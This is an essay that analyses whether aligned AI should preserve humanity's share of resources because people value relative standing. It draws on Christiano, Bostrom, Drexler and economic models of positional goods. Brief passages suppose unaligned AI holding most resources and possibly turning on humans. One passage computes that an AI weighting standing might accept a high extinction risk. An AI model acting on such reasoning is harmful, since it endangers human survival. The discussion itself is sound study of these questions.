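# Relative standing as a reason to preserve humanity's share of resources

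## Humanity's share, absolute resources and relative standing

In discussions of advanced AI, humanity's share is the fraction of all resources that humans control, as opposed to the amount. The share can fall while the amount grows. Suppose AI multiplies the world's wealth a millionfold, and humans end up with 1% of it while AI systems with their own aims hold the rest. Humans would be ten thousand times richer than before, but their share would have fallen from 100% to 1%.

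These people can have all the food, medicine and comfort they want, but they have lost any say over what happens to the other 99%, and perhaps their safety, if the holders of the 99% turn on them. They have also gone from being the richest and most powerful agents on the planet to being a minor party. Some people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what humans want, measure success by humanity's share of resources. Share preservation is the proposal that aligned AI should keep this share from falling. One possible reason for it is that people care about status, relative wealth and standing among rivals, which a larger absolute amount cannot provide if others gain even more. These are relative values, meaning that satisfying them depends on how one's holdings compare with someone else's.

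### Share as influence over the future

The best-known argument about shares of resources comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), and it does not rest on status. Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and asks whether humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes. In an answer borrowed from Jessica Taylor, the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, and the groups together should end up with 99%.

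That argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with equal resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much. Christiano limits the assumption to "flexible" influence, which people can put to many uses later, because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is easiest to meet in ordinary money-making, where an aligned AI can copy the unaligned AI's investments and pay the proceeds to humans.

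He does not think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it, in which case "build a very smart AI" is a strategy that humans cannot copy for their own ends. Threats are another. A 1% minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority has no matching threat to make. Humans also spend on things other than the future. If the AI put everything it had into long-run influence and humans put in only a tenth, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI's 1% become about 10%. (Money that people spend on outranking one another today would presumably fall on the wrong side of that ledger.)

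Christiano focuses on fractions of resources rather than amounts because he thinks present decisions barely alter what is achievable in the long run. That depends mostly on facts about distant stars, and a delay of a few decades is trivial over astronomical time. Short of causing extinction, what people can change is the relative weight of different preferences in deciding the outcome. This influence is relative, since doubling everyone's resources leaves everyone's weight unchanged. But humans want it for what they will later do with it, so the argument doesn't require anyone to mind being outranked. Wei Dai commented under Christiano's post that working towards strategy-stealing makes sense only if the influence it secures would get humans most of what they "really" want. For someone who values standing, keeping the share would already be part of what they want.

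Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, considers whether shares last. In his simple model, people use existing resources to produce new ones, and whoever controls the existing resources controls the new ones. Christiano sorts resources by the values they serve, so an owner with mixed motives counts as several parties. Resources serving patient values are all reinvested, while those serving impatient values are spent, until nearly all resources serve patient values. The distribution then stops changing, and a windfall of 1% of the world's resources remains a 1% share for a very long time.

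Christiano calls this model naive and says the evidence contradicts it, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. He attributes this to the fact that the most important resources are people, and nobody can really control the next generation of them. Machine intelligence could change this. Once cheap AI pushes human wages below subsistence, value lies in machines, land and ideas, which an owner can keep and pass on. The shares of resources held at about that time might then "crystallize". He considers this plausible though far from certain, and says explicitly that he is making a prediction, not a claim about what ought to happen.

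Trammell and Patel (2025) give a recent, more economic version of the argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Workers and machines have so far complemented each other, so adding machines per worker raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine. This kept the accumulation of capital by the rich in check. If AI and robots can replace labour altogether, that check disappears, and without heavy redistribution nearly everything eventually belongs to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most. Trammell and Patel offer advice on joining that group to readers concerned with their "place in the future distribution", which they distinguish from a reader's "absolute future budget".

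The industrial revolution gives a reason to doubt that old wealth keeps its share. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how industrialists who started with much less quickly overtook landowners, because factories and supply chains were largely new forms of capital, with higher returns than land and far more room to grow. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to overtake humans in the same way, since they will know first which new assets matter, and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. If that is right, owning most of the world's capital when human-level AI arrives will not be enough to preserve humanity's share. People would also have to work and pay to preserve it, and they would need a reason to do so.

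### When a small share is enough

Many of the things people want do not require a large share of resources. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what changes for public policy if machines far exceed human intelligence and output soars. Their answer on distribution depends on satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. A small fraction of a vast economy could be enough to do so.

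They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give every human a basic income of $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $300 trillion a year. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level depending on how one converts currencies. That is about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks output could double every year or even every month once machines match human minds. If output grew a millionfold, as wealth does in the opening case, the same income would cost less than 0.001% of it.

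From examples like this, Bostrom and colleagues derive a policy goal called epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. The goal is for the powerful to give at least a tiny fraction of resources to every satiable value that meets little objection apart from the resources it uses. If an extremely rich state could lift the whole world out of poverty with 0.1% of its GDP, giving that 0.1% rather than nothing would matter enormously, while giving 10% instead might add little. By this reasoning, the 1% that humans keep in the opening case is a very generous share.

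A wish for standing fails the clause about objections because it conflicts with other people's wishes. Everyone can eat well once food is cheap, but neighbours cannot all be richer than one another, however much the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They even list continuity among their goals, partly because a machine-intelligence revolution could reshuffle people's present ranks in wealth, power and status, and those who expect to lose have reason to dislike that. They lean towards the view that the desire for power can be satisfied, suggesting that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

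Scott Alexander has put the abundance argument in terms of personal savings. He was answering well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear landing in a "permanent underclass" if they are not rich before AI takes over all work. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* says the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in some AI magnate's galaxy. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, from January 2026, gives the arithmetic. After hundredfold growth, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings stays as well off as now if charity and government together redistribute 1% of wealth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. By his figures, charity in the United States now redistributes about 2% of income and government 25%. Alexander concedes that "Pride might matter", because even if everyone is rich, it could grate if your neighbour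 owns a moon 20% bigger than yours forever. He suggests seeking some other kind of distinction, because wealth is only one of many sources of status.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes a related argument that people have less reason to fight over shares when resources grow enormously. He considers two actors who each hold half of a stock of resources. While the stock is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense. If the stock grows by half, an even split makes each actor 1.5 times as rich as before. Seizing 90% makes one actor 2.7 times as rich and leaves the other with less than a third of what it started with, so the larger share is worth fighting for. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, an even split makes each actor 1,000 times as rich. Seizing 90% makes the winner 1,800 times as rich, and even the loser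 is 200 times as rich as at the start. Drexler argues that, from the starting point, going from 1,000 to 1,800 times adds little to a gain already so large, while a war to get it could destroy everything.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the phrase "seen from the starting point". Economists often model satisfaction as the logarithm of wealth, and on that model the step from 50% to 90% adds the same satisfaction however large the total is. Drexler admits this in a note and rests the case on psychology, arguing that someone who receives $100,000 a year would be far keener to double it than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million. He adds that the argument requires a single decision about a huge expansion and may not hold for a series of small ones. So if actors settle their shares bit by bit and grow used to each new level of wealth, the motive to fight may come back.

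He also grants that concern for relative status limits how far growth can reconcile people's goals. Growth helps "to some degree", because it lets everyone have a high standard of living even if wealth is very unequal, but the value that some people place on power over others "remains problematic". Growth helps people who object to being poorer because they live badly, but not people who object to having less than someone else.

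### Positional goods

Economists call a good positional when its value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. The Austrian-born British economist and journalist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1977), but the idea is older. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described how people display costly possessions and idle time to show their place in society.

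Hirsch counted two different kinds of good as positional. Some, such as status, superiority and power, consist in a comparison with other people. Others, such as land for a suburban house or a quiet holiday, are limited in supply and spoiled by crowding. In both cases, economic growth delivers less than people expect. The first person in a family to earn a degree may still find it harder to get a good job than a grandfather who never went to college, if enough other people now have better degrees. Hirsch told the *New York Times* that material growth could no longer deliver its old promise "to make everyone middle-class".

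The American economist Robert Frank, who developed the idea further, reserves the term for goods that people value for their relative quality. This excludes land, which people also value for what it produces. Frank is mainly interested in the harm buyers do to one another. A person who buys a higher rank pushes others down without compensating them, so everyone spends more on rank than they would if they could agree to stop. He calls the result a positional arms race and would restrain it with a tax on luxuries.

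The medieval Tuscan town of San Gimignano is a favourite illustration of competition for relative standing. Its leading families built about eighty towers to advertise their power, not to live in. In an analysis that goes back to the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, the owner of a tall tower consumes a positive amount of status, and the family in the lower building next door consumes a negative amount because it has to live with the other family's power. In a pure case, the two amounts sum to zero.

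Humanity's share works the same way, since the human share and everyone else's always add up to 100%, and any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. However, Hirsch's two kinds of good differ in how humans could lose them to AI systems. Humans with 1% of the world's wealth could lose a bidding war over something fixed in supply, such as the world's most beautiful beach, which Trammell and Patel expect quadrillionaires to bid up. The AI systems would need only money and some use for a beach. To lose status, humans would also have to see the AI systems as competitors. A family in San Gimignano minded the tower next door, but it is less clear that it would have minded a cliff of the same height.

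### Three reasons to care about share

Someone who objects to the 1% outcome might be thinking of the good that the other 99% could have done. On many impersonal moral views, the value of a future grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) show in *No Easy Eutopia* how demanding these linear views are. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody puts the remaining galaxies to very good use. A large share would not be enough on its own, since most ways of using resources probably fall far short of the best.

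Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this also applies to most moral views that put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that its value still grows almost linearly with its size. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough, a small share of resources can achieve nearly all the possible good. But such views become extremely sensitive to anything bad in the future if they add up goods and bads separately, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is the more natural method.

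Self-interest can also be a reason to want more resources. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of the coming decades, ends with some people buying up other people's galaxies while everyone stays rich by today's standards. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that the stakes are "lifespans, not mansions". It argues that resources ultimately buy energy and computation, which buy years of life, so the owner of one galaxy dies roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. If that is right, even a purely selfish person with no interest in rank has a use for more than a moon. That person still wants an amount of resources rather than a share. The same is true of people with impersonal linear values, who would gain as much if the total doubled and the share stayed the same as they would if the share doubled.

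Relative power is a different reason to want a large share. A party with 1% of resources may keep it only as long as the party with 99% allows. As a commenter under *Contra AI 2040* put it, "Property is power". People with this concern want a large share for security, so a guarantee they could trust would satisfy them just as well.

If total resources doubled, or humanity's 1% became perfectly safe, someone who values relative standing as an end would have just as much reason to mind that humans have become a minor party. Only people like this care about the comparison itself, so the argument from standing has to rest on them.

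### The argument from standing

The argument runs as follows:

1. People value standing for its own sake. Part of what they want is to have as much as others or more, and extra wealth does not supply this when others gain more still.
2. The others with whom people compare themselves include AI systems, or whoever ends up holding the rest of the world's resources.
3. Such relative values count among the values that aligned AI should serve.
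4. Therefore aligned AI should aim to keep humanity's share from falling, and not only to increase the amount that humans have.

Hardly anyone in the debate denies that people value standing. Drexler and Alexander both concede it, though they argue that abundance makes shares matter less. How much people value standing is still an open question, and it matters because almost any drawback would outweigh a weak preference.

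The claim about comparison is much less secure. In Alexander's example, the owner of the bigger moon is a neighbour, presumably a human one. Economists call the people someone compares themselves with a reference group. If everyone's reference group contains only humans, AI systems could hold 99% of everything without lowering anyone's rank.

The phrase "whoever ends up holding the rest" raises a further difficulty, because the AI systems holding the 99% could be obeying a few thousand human owners. Humanity's share would then not have fallen at all, since humans would control everything, yet the standing of nearly everyone else would have collapsed. Because standing belongs primarily to individuals and share is a total for the species, the two are linked only if people compare themselves with AI directly or care about humanity's rank as a group, as some people care about their country's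 rank.

Christiano remarked in 2014 that the cosmopolitan willingness to let machines own much of the future is itself a product of human preferences. The wish to stay ahead of machines is an equally real human preference. Someone might think it small-minded to resent prosperous machines and want aligned AI to ignore that resentment, but they would need an ethical reason to favor the generous preference over the competitive one.

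Even if all three premises are true, they do not fully support the conclusion. They support treating share as one consideration among others, because people who value standing also value health, comfort and long life, which depend on the absolute amount of resources. An AI that cared only about share would prefer today's world, in which humans hold all resources, to the one in which they hold 1% and are ten thousand times richer.

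## What models of relative preferences imply about share

If total resources are fixed, any increase in humanity's share also increases the amount humans hold. Someone who cares only about amounts and someone who cares only about standing then want the same thing, so an aligned AI could serve both with one policy. They can disagree if the total varies and humans have to choose between a large share of a smaller total and a small share of a larger one. They can also disagree if humans already hold so much that more resources would improve only their relative standing.

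Economists have modelled relative preferences since the 1940s, and simple versions of their models yield an answer in both situations. Nobody has tested these models at anything near the scale of an AI transition, so their results are mainly useful for identifying which assumptions matter.

### When the total can grow

In 1949 the American economist James Duesenberry tried to explain why rich families save a larger part of their income than poor families do, even though a country's savings rate stays roughly constant as everyone gets richer. He proposed that saving depends on a family's position in its local comparison group and on its own past peak of consumption. This would explain the roughly constant national rate, because every family keeps its position if all incomes double. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) defends Duesenberry's theory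 against its better-known rivals.

A simple formula for satisfaction has the same feature:

u = ln x − γ ln r

Here x is what a person has, r is what the reference group has, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each doubling of x worth the same. The degree of positionality, γ, is the percentage of their own income a person would give up to lower the reference group's income by one percent. Only x matters when γ = 0, while at γ = 1 the formula becomes ln(x/r), so only the ratio of x to r matters.

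Now let total wealth grow G-fold while humanity's share falls from 100% to s. For simplicity, suppose that all humans have equal wealth before and after, so each person's holdings grow by a factor of sG. Suppose also that people compare themselves with the average over all holders of wealth, human and AI, and that the AI holders are few next to eight billion humans. The headcount then hardly changes, and the average grows G-fold. Satisfaction changes by

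ln(sG) − γ ln G

which is positive when s is greater than 1/G^(1−γ). The table applies this to a millionfold expansion. Its last column gives the growth in the total that would make up for losing half of humanity's share.

| γ | Smallest share that leaves people no worse off than today | Growth that makes up for a halved share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 2-fold |
| 0.164 | 0.001% | 2.3-fold |
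| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | 6% | 32-fold |
| 1 | 100% | none is enough |

Surveys give an estimate of 0.164 for γ. At that value, relative preferences barely change the conclusion. If the world's resources grew a millionfold, humans could keep only a thousandth of one percent of them and still be better off. If they kept 1%, they would be better off as long as γ was below two thirds.

The last column matters more for policy, because people deciding how to develop AI will compare possible futures with one another, not only with the present. Suppose one policy keeps humanity's share at 100% but slows growth, while another lets the share fall to 50%. Someone with no relative preferences would accept the slower policy if it reduced the eventual total by less than half. Someone with γ = 0.5 would accept it if the reduction were less than three quarters. Relative preferences therefore justify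 giving up more growth to preserve share, but unless γ is close to 1, enough growth can still outweigh a loss of share.

These thresholds extrapolate far beyond any data. No one has ever had a reference group whose wealth grew a millionfold, and the formula assumes that γ stays constant over that whole range. Because γ is in an exponent, small errors in it also produce large errors in the threshold. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the smallest acceptable share by four.

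The choice of a ratio matters even more than the value of γ. Some economists use a difference instead. In Dynan and Ravina's *Increasing Income Inequality, External Habits, and Self-Reported Happiness*, satisfaction depends on c − γC, where c is a person's own consumption and C is the reference group's. They report that Ravina had earlier estimated γ to be between a quarter and a third for credit-card holders who compared themselves with other residents of their city.

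Applying the difference formula to the same expansion, with holdings in place of consumption, gives a threshold of almost exactly γ, however large G is. If γ is 0.25, humans would need to keep about 25% of everything to be no worse off than today, and with 1% they would feel far poorer than they do now. The two formulas give much the same results for people with similar incomes, who make up most of the evidence, but very different results for a person with a hundredth of the average. At the same γ, the ratio formula implies that such a person would give up 0.25% of what they have to lower the average by 1%, while the difference formula implies 25%, which is hard to believe. That favours the ratio formula, but only as a judgement of plausibility.

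In Abel (1990), *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, people compare their consumption with the previous period's average. Under that assumption, a sudden AI boom would feel better at first than it would later. Someone with γ = 0.8 who ended up in the 1% case would at first be delighted to be ten thousand times richer. Once they were comparing themselves with the new average, they would be less satisfied than before the boom.

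### Who counts in the average

If people compare themselves only with other humans, then x and r both grow by sG, and the change in satisfaction is

(1 − γ) ln(sG)

AI's holdings no longer appear in the expression. The product sG is the factor by which human holdings grow, so share matters here only because it affects how much humans own. For any γ below 1, people gain whenever humans end up with more than they have today. If total resources grow a millionfold, that requires only a share above 0.0001%.

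Relative preferences still make growth less satisfying, because other people get richer too. In the 1% case with γ = 0.5, each person gains half as much satisfaction as someone who doesn't compare themselves with others. If AI holders also count in the average, the gain falls to a quarter. But if only humans count, taking resources back from AI helps people only by making them richer, and doesn't improve anyone's standing among other people.

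Someone who includes AI systems in the reference group still has to decide how many of them there are. *Large Economies with Social Types* (2026) measures the group's consumption as an average per member, so the standard does not depend on the group's size. Suppose AI systems hold 99% of wealth. If there are ninety-nine of them for every human, humans have exactly the average wealth across humans and AI systems. If there is only one system, humans have about a hundredth of the average.

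For software, the number of wealth holders may be largely a matter of bookkeeping. A company that runs a million copies of a model could count them as one holder or as a million. It would be odd if human satisfaction depended on that choice, which suggests that an average over all holders poorly describes how people would feel about rich machines. People might instead compare themselves with AI as a single bloc, or with a few conspicuous systems.

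### When people already have enough

The logarithm never levels off, so a further doubling of wealth is always worth something. Many people doubt that this is true of comfort, health or entertainment, and the case for epsilon-magnanimity, giving every satiable value a tiny slice of a vast economy, depends on its being false. If absolute wants can be satisfied, relative ones play a larger part in the choice. A formula with this property is

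V = (1 − w) · x/(x + k) + w · s

The first term represents absolute wants. If holdings x are measured in multiples of present wealth and k is 100, this term reaches half its maximum when people are a hundred times richer than today and 99% of its maximum when they are ten thousand times richer. The second term is humanity's share, with weight w. Setting w to the survey figure of 0.164 is only illustrative, because a weight in a sum is not the same as a degree of positionality.

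| Outcome | Absolute term | Relative term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with a 100% share | 0.008 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| Millionfold growth, 1% share | 0.828 | 0.002 | 0.829 |
| Millionfold growth, 99% share | 0.836 | 0.162 | 0.998 |

Even the 1% outcome is far better than today, mainly because of growth. But about 95% of the difference between the 1% and 99% outcomes comes from the relative term. People in both outcomes have nearly all they can use, so a larger share would mainly improve their standing.

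Giving weight to relative standing greatly increases the risk of extinction worth accepting. Suppose humans could settle for a guaranteed 1% share, or try for 99% with some chance of extinction, which scores zero. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below about 1% when w = 0, but that threshold rises to about 17% when w = 0.164. An AI that gave this much weight to standing might therefore take serious risks with human survival to keep humans ahead.

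The 95% figure does not measure how strongly people care. If w were only 0.01, the relative term would still account for half of the difference between the two outcomes, but that difference would be tiny, and people would accept a risk of only about 2%. A weak preference can decide a choice when stronger ones are already satisfied, but that does not make the choice important.

The result also depends on assuming that the absolute term levels off and the relative term does not. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) analyses a similar trade-off within one person, between the pleasure of spending money and the pleasure of having it. If the pleasure of having money fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending it as wealth grows, the rich spend a shrinking fraction of their wealth. If both fade at the same rate, the fraction settles at a constant. If the pleasure of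 having money fades faster, it eventually stops affecting how much the very rich spend.

The same reasoning applies to share. In the logarithmic formula, absolute and relative wants fade at the same rate, so neither comes to dominate. In the formula with satiation, relative wants do not fade, so once growth has satisfied absolute wants, nearly all remaining gains in welfare depend on relative standing. If the desire for standing also faded, because people 10% of the way to the top were satisfied with their position, a large share would no longer be especially important.

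### Ratios, ranks and contests

Economists disagree about the shape of relative preferences, and the shape determines which increases in humanity's share are most valuable. For humans with a single AI rival and a fixed amount of resources, the next table divides the total gain from raising humanity's share from 1% to 99% into four steps.

| Form of comparison | 1% to 10% | 10% to 40% | 40% to 60% | 60% to 99% |
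|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the average | 50% | 30% | 9% | 11% |
| Rank | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Contest, chance proportional to resources | 9% | 31% | 20% | 40% |
| Contest that favours the larger side (λ = 2) | 1% | 30% | 38% | 31% |

If people compare resources by ratio, their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of humanity's share. Each doubling of the share then adds the same satisfaction, and going from 1% to 10% adds as much as going from 10% to 100%. Someone with this preference should care a lot about avoiding a very small share and rather little about whether humans end up with 60% or 99%.

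When preferences depend on rank, the benefit of a larger share comes in jumps. If humans want to be first, they gain everything as they pass 50% and nothing from changes in their share above or below that point. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026) illustrate these jumps in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* with an example in which three people have spent 20, 15 and 15 on a visible luxury. A fourth person who spends 15 or less comes last. Spending 16 puts that person in second place, and spending more makes no difference until the total exceeds 20.

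The linear form arises from contests. In a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, rivals compete for a fixed prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its fraction of the resources committed. A side with 30% of those resources has a 30% chance of winning, so every percentage point is worth the same. The relative term in the formula with satiation has this form. It suits someone who wants a single indivisible position, such as the final say over what happens to the galaxy.

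A contest can also favour the larger side. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, divides control of AI labour among households by raising each household's relative wealth to a power λ and scaling the results to fit the fixed total. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same, and at λ = 1 the division is proportional to wealth. As λ grows, the richest take nearly everything, so the contest becomes one to be the richest. With two sides and λ = 2, a side with 40% of the wealth gets control of 31% of the AI labour, and a side with 1% gets about a hundredth of one percent. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a proportional rule for goods in fixed supply, in which each person's access follows their shares of purchasing power and ownership.

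Rank and averages also respond in opposite ways to the number of AI systems. If a thousand AI systems own 99% of the world, the average rises sharply, but a typical human falls only a thousand places in a list of eight billion. If 80 billion AI systems each own slightly more than the richest human, the average hardly moves relative to human wealth, but every human is in the bottom tenth. In Xiao (2024), *Allocating Positional Goods*, a person's status is the fraction of people below them plus half the fraction level with them, so average status is always one half, whatever anyone owns. With those 80 billion systems in the ranking, the human average would drop to about one twentieth, and the rest of the status would go to AI systems, which might get no satisfaction from it.

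A laboratory experiment by Freer and colleagues provides some evidence about which form is right. In it, 224 people earned tokens they could spend on digital decals, whose only use was comparison with three other players. Someone who wants rank would spend one token more than the next player down and keep the rest. Only about a third of purchases fitted that pattern, and the proportion hardly changed when players could revise their choices after seeing what the others had bought.

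In the best of the seven models, people compare themselves with each rival separately. They mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and each further increase in a gap matters less than the one before. In Freer and colleagues' standard example of this model, envy of any one rival has a ceiling. An AI system a million times richer than a human would cause hardly more envy than one a thousand times richer. Raising humanity's share from 1% to 2% would relieve almost none of the envy, because humans would still be far behind.

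This result comes from tokens worth 50 pence, so it is weak evidence about how people would value galaxies. It still weakens the case for the linear form, under which share matters most once other wants are satisfied. If comparisons matter less as the gap grows, people who have lost the lead by a wide margin have little standing left to protect.

### Races for position

Relative preferences also affect how people behave before shares are settled. People with such preferences are harmed when others outrank them. Economists call this harm a positional externality, and it drives positional arms races.

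Frank adds that concern for relative position leads to overspending only when it is stronger for some goods than for others. Rival countries overspend on weapons because they care more about relative position in weapons than in domestic consumption. If they cared equally about both, the attraction of extra weapons would exactly offset the discomfort of lower consumption, and there would be no arms race. He thinks households similarly care more about relative position in housing than in leisure, so they buy houses that are too large and take too little time off.

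A race for a fixed prize can waste much or all of the prize's value. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each side's chance of winning is its fraction of the total spending. If each side chooses its best response to the other, both spend 25. Each has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had spent 1, but together they have spent half the prize's value. If the contest favours the larger spender more strongly, with chances proportional to the square of spending (λ = 2), both spend 50, which together equals the prize's full value.

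Economic growth does not end competition for rank. In *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, Hopkins and Kornienko model people who care about their rank in the consumption of one positional good. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on that good, and a person with a given income is worse off because the same income now buys a lower rank. People would presumably spend some of the wealth that AI creates on the same competition.

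How far a race spreads depends again on the form of comparison. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, replaces rank with distance. Status is

S = −αD − βA

where D is the average gap between a person and those above them, and A is the average gap between that person and those below, both taken over the whole population. The weight α says how much people mind being behind. The weight β is negative for people who enjoy being ahead and positive for those who dislike it. If β = −α, status becomes α times the difference between own consumption and the average, which is a version of the difference formula.

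In models where people care about rank, they compete with those just below them, so new wealth at the very top does not affect the poor or the middle class. It does in models where people care about how far ahead or behind they are. Hopkins finds that when people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, higher incomes for the rich can make the middle class spend more and feel worse, even though its own income has not changed. Very rich AI systems could have the same effect on all of humanity if people compare themselves with those systems.

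Households can also race to accumulate wealth without caring about status. In Maresca's model, they want AI labour for the income it brings. Its total supply is fixed and divided according to relative wealth, so each household saves more to get a larger share. Because they all do this, none gains a larger share, and they all give up consumption without benefit. In Maresca's simulations with proportional division, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households accept low returns on productive capital because owning it also gives them a claim on AI labour.

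Several remedies keep the ranking and remove the waste. In Xiao's model, buyers of status can compete in an auction. Everyone pays their bid, and the highest bidders get the highest places. If the proceeds go back to everyone equally, the people who value status most get it and the money is not lost. Frank's tax on luxuries works on the same principle.

Another remedy would be an agreement between humans and AI systems to freeze their shares, but both sides would welcome it only if competition for standing harmed them both. Hopkins considers the case where people compare themselves only with those who are richer, and likens the rich to a factory that pollutes a river and suffers nothing itself. In that case, a policy that maximises total welfare leaves the rich worse off. AI systems that did not care about their standing relative to humans would be in the same position as the factory, with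 no reason of their own to give up growth for the sake of human pride.

### Order within humanity

If people mostly compare themselves with other people, relative preferences give them a strong interest in how wealth is distributed among humans. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways a machine-intelligence revolution could upset that distribution. One is concentration, in which income or influence becomes more unequal, with a single owner of everything as the extreme. The other is permutation, in which future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence.

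They do not predict concentration or permutation, but think extreme versions of both are more likely in such a revolution than in ordinary times. AI that replaces labour would concentrate wealth by shifting income towards capital, because capital income has always been less equal than wages. The first group to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Automated policing could let a regime keep power without wider support, and so keep more of the country's output for itself. Permutation could come from technological upheaval that ruins some fortunes and makes others. Owning a little of everything is only partial protection, because ordinary investors cannot buy into many private companies, and someone who wins an enormous bet can overtake even the best-diversified fortune.

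The formula for comparisons among humans shows how permutation affects satisfaction. If human wealth grows ten-thousandfold, with γ = 0.5, and everyone keeps their place, everyone gains 4.6 units of satisfaction. If someone with ten times the average wealth instead changes places with someone who has a tenth of the average, the person who falls is a hundred times richer than before but no more satisfied, because the loss of standing cancels the gain from growth. The person who rises gains 9.2 units.

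The average gain for the two is still 4.6, so permutation in this model transfers satisfaction without reducing the total. People have good reason to oppose it if they now rank high and to hope for it if they rank low. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about a lottery in which people draw one another's fortunes, which would benefit the poor on average. They add that people who want redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and would not be content with a few of the poor swapping places with the rich. The case for keeping everyone's rank is stronger if people mind losing a place more than they enjoy gaining one, or if the upheaval destroys wealth.

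Reducing inequality can make some people worse off if people care about rank. Hopkins and Kornienko, in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, find that raising the incomes of the poorest makes them better off but increases competition, so people in the middle can end up worse off even if their own incomes also rise. A generous basic income paid for by AI might have this effect. People in the middle would be richer, but they would have to spend more to keep the same rank.

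If satisfaction is logarithmic, concentrating wealth takes more satisfaction from the many than it gives to the few. Suppose that humans keep 100% of a millionfold economy, but 1% of them own 99% of it. Each of the others is then about ten thousand times richer than today, nearly the same as if AI took 99% and humans divided the rest equally. If γ is 0.5 and people compare themselves with the human average, those others gain 2.3 units of satisfaction under the human elite and 4.6 under the AI systems. The wish for standing among other humans would therefore lead 99% of people to prefer the AI outcome, even though preserving humanity's share would favour the one with a human elite.

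This comparison also assumes that a distant elite affects people at all. Frank argues that evolution made people sensitive mainly to local rank, because falling behind nearby rivals could be fatal while the fortunes of distant strangers made little difference. If so, most people could ignore trillionaires as easily as rich AI systems, and would care much more about whether the AI boom reversed their position among neighbours and colleagues.

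## Which status goods stay scarce when AI makes other goods cheap

How much standing humans would lose to richer AI systems depends on what people compete for once machines make most goods for almost nothing. No such economy has existed, so economists and philosophers have to predict from models and thought experiments. They mostly expect competition to move to whatever stays scarce. Humanity's share of resources may hardly affect competition for things only humans can supply, but if humans held just 1% of resources, the holders of the other 99% could outbid them for land.

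### Human time as a status good

Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, argue that status seekers would turn to human time. They begin with three properties of status. Other people confer it, so nobody can buy it directly, and people instead buy visible things that earn it. One person can gain status only if someone else loses it. And competition for status grows as societies get richer, because people spend a smaller share of their money on necessities.

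They then imagine an "all you can want machine", which makes any good or service at no cost. At first only some people have one. The most popular goods become cheap, while work the machines haven't yet taken over becomes relatively expensive, as teaching and medical care did when factories became more productive (Baumol's cost disease). Eventually everyone has a machine, and the price of everything it makes falls to zero.

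Free goods are useless for showing status. Alfano and Maffettone's example is a Prada trainer that sells for €870 and differs from cheaper shoes mainly in its logo. If anyone could have a perfect copy for nothing, wearing a pair would no longer set the wearer apart. People who still wanted to stand out would need something machines can't multiply, such as human time, which is limited to 24 hours a day per person. So they would look for goods and services that take other people's time, such as a hand-sewn shirt.

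The tailor would want something in return, and the main thing the buyer would have left to offer is their own time, so people would keep working in exchange for one another's work. Since direct swaps are awkward when skills differ, Alfano and Maffettone expect money and a labour market to survive too.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "something scarce" to "human time". Land by the sea would still be scarce, and so would Van Gogh's paintings, which Alfano and Maffettone use as an example of fixed supply. Status seekers who competed for these goods would create little work. Alfano and Maffettone also concede that their argument fails if the machine can copy human beings, because human time would then be plentiful too.

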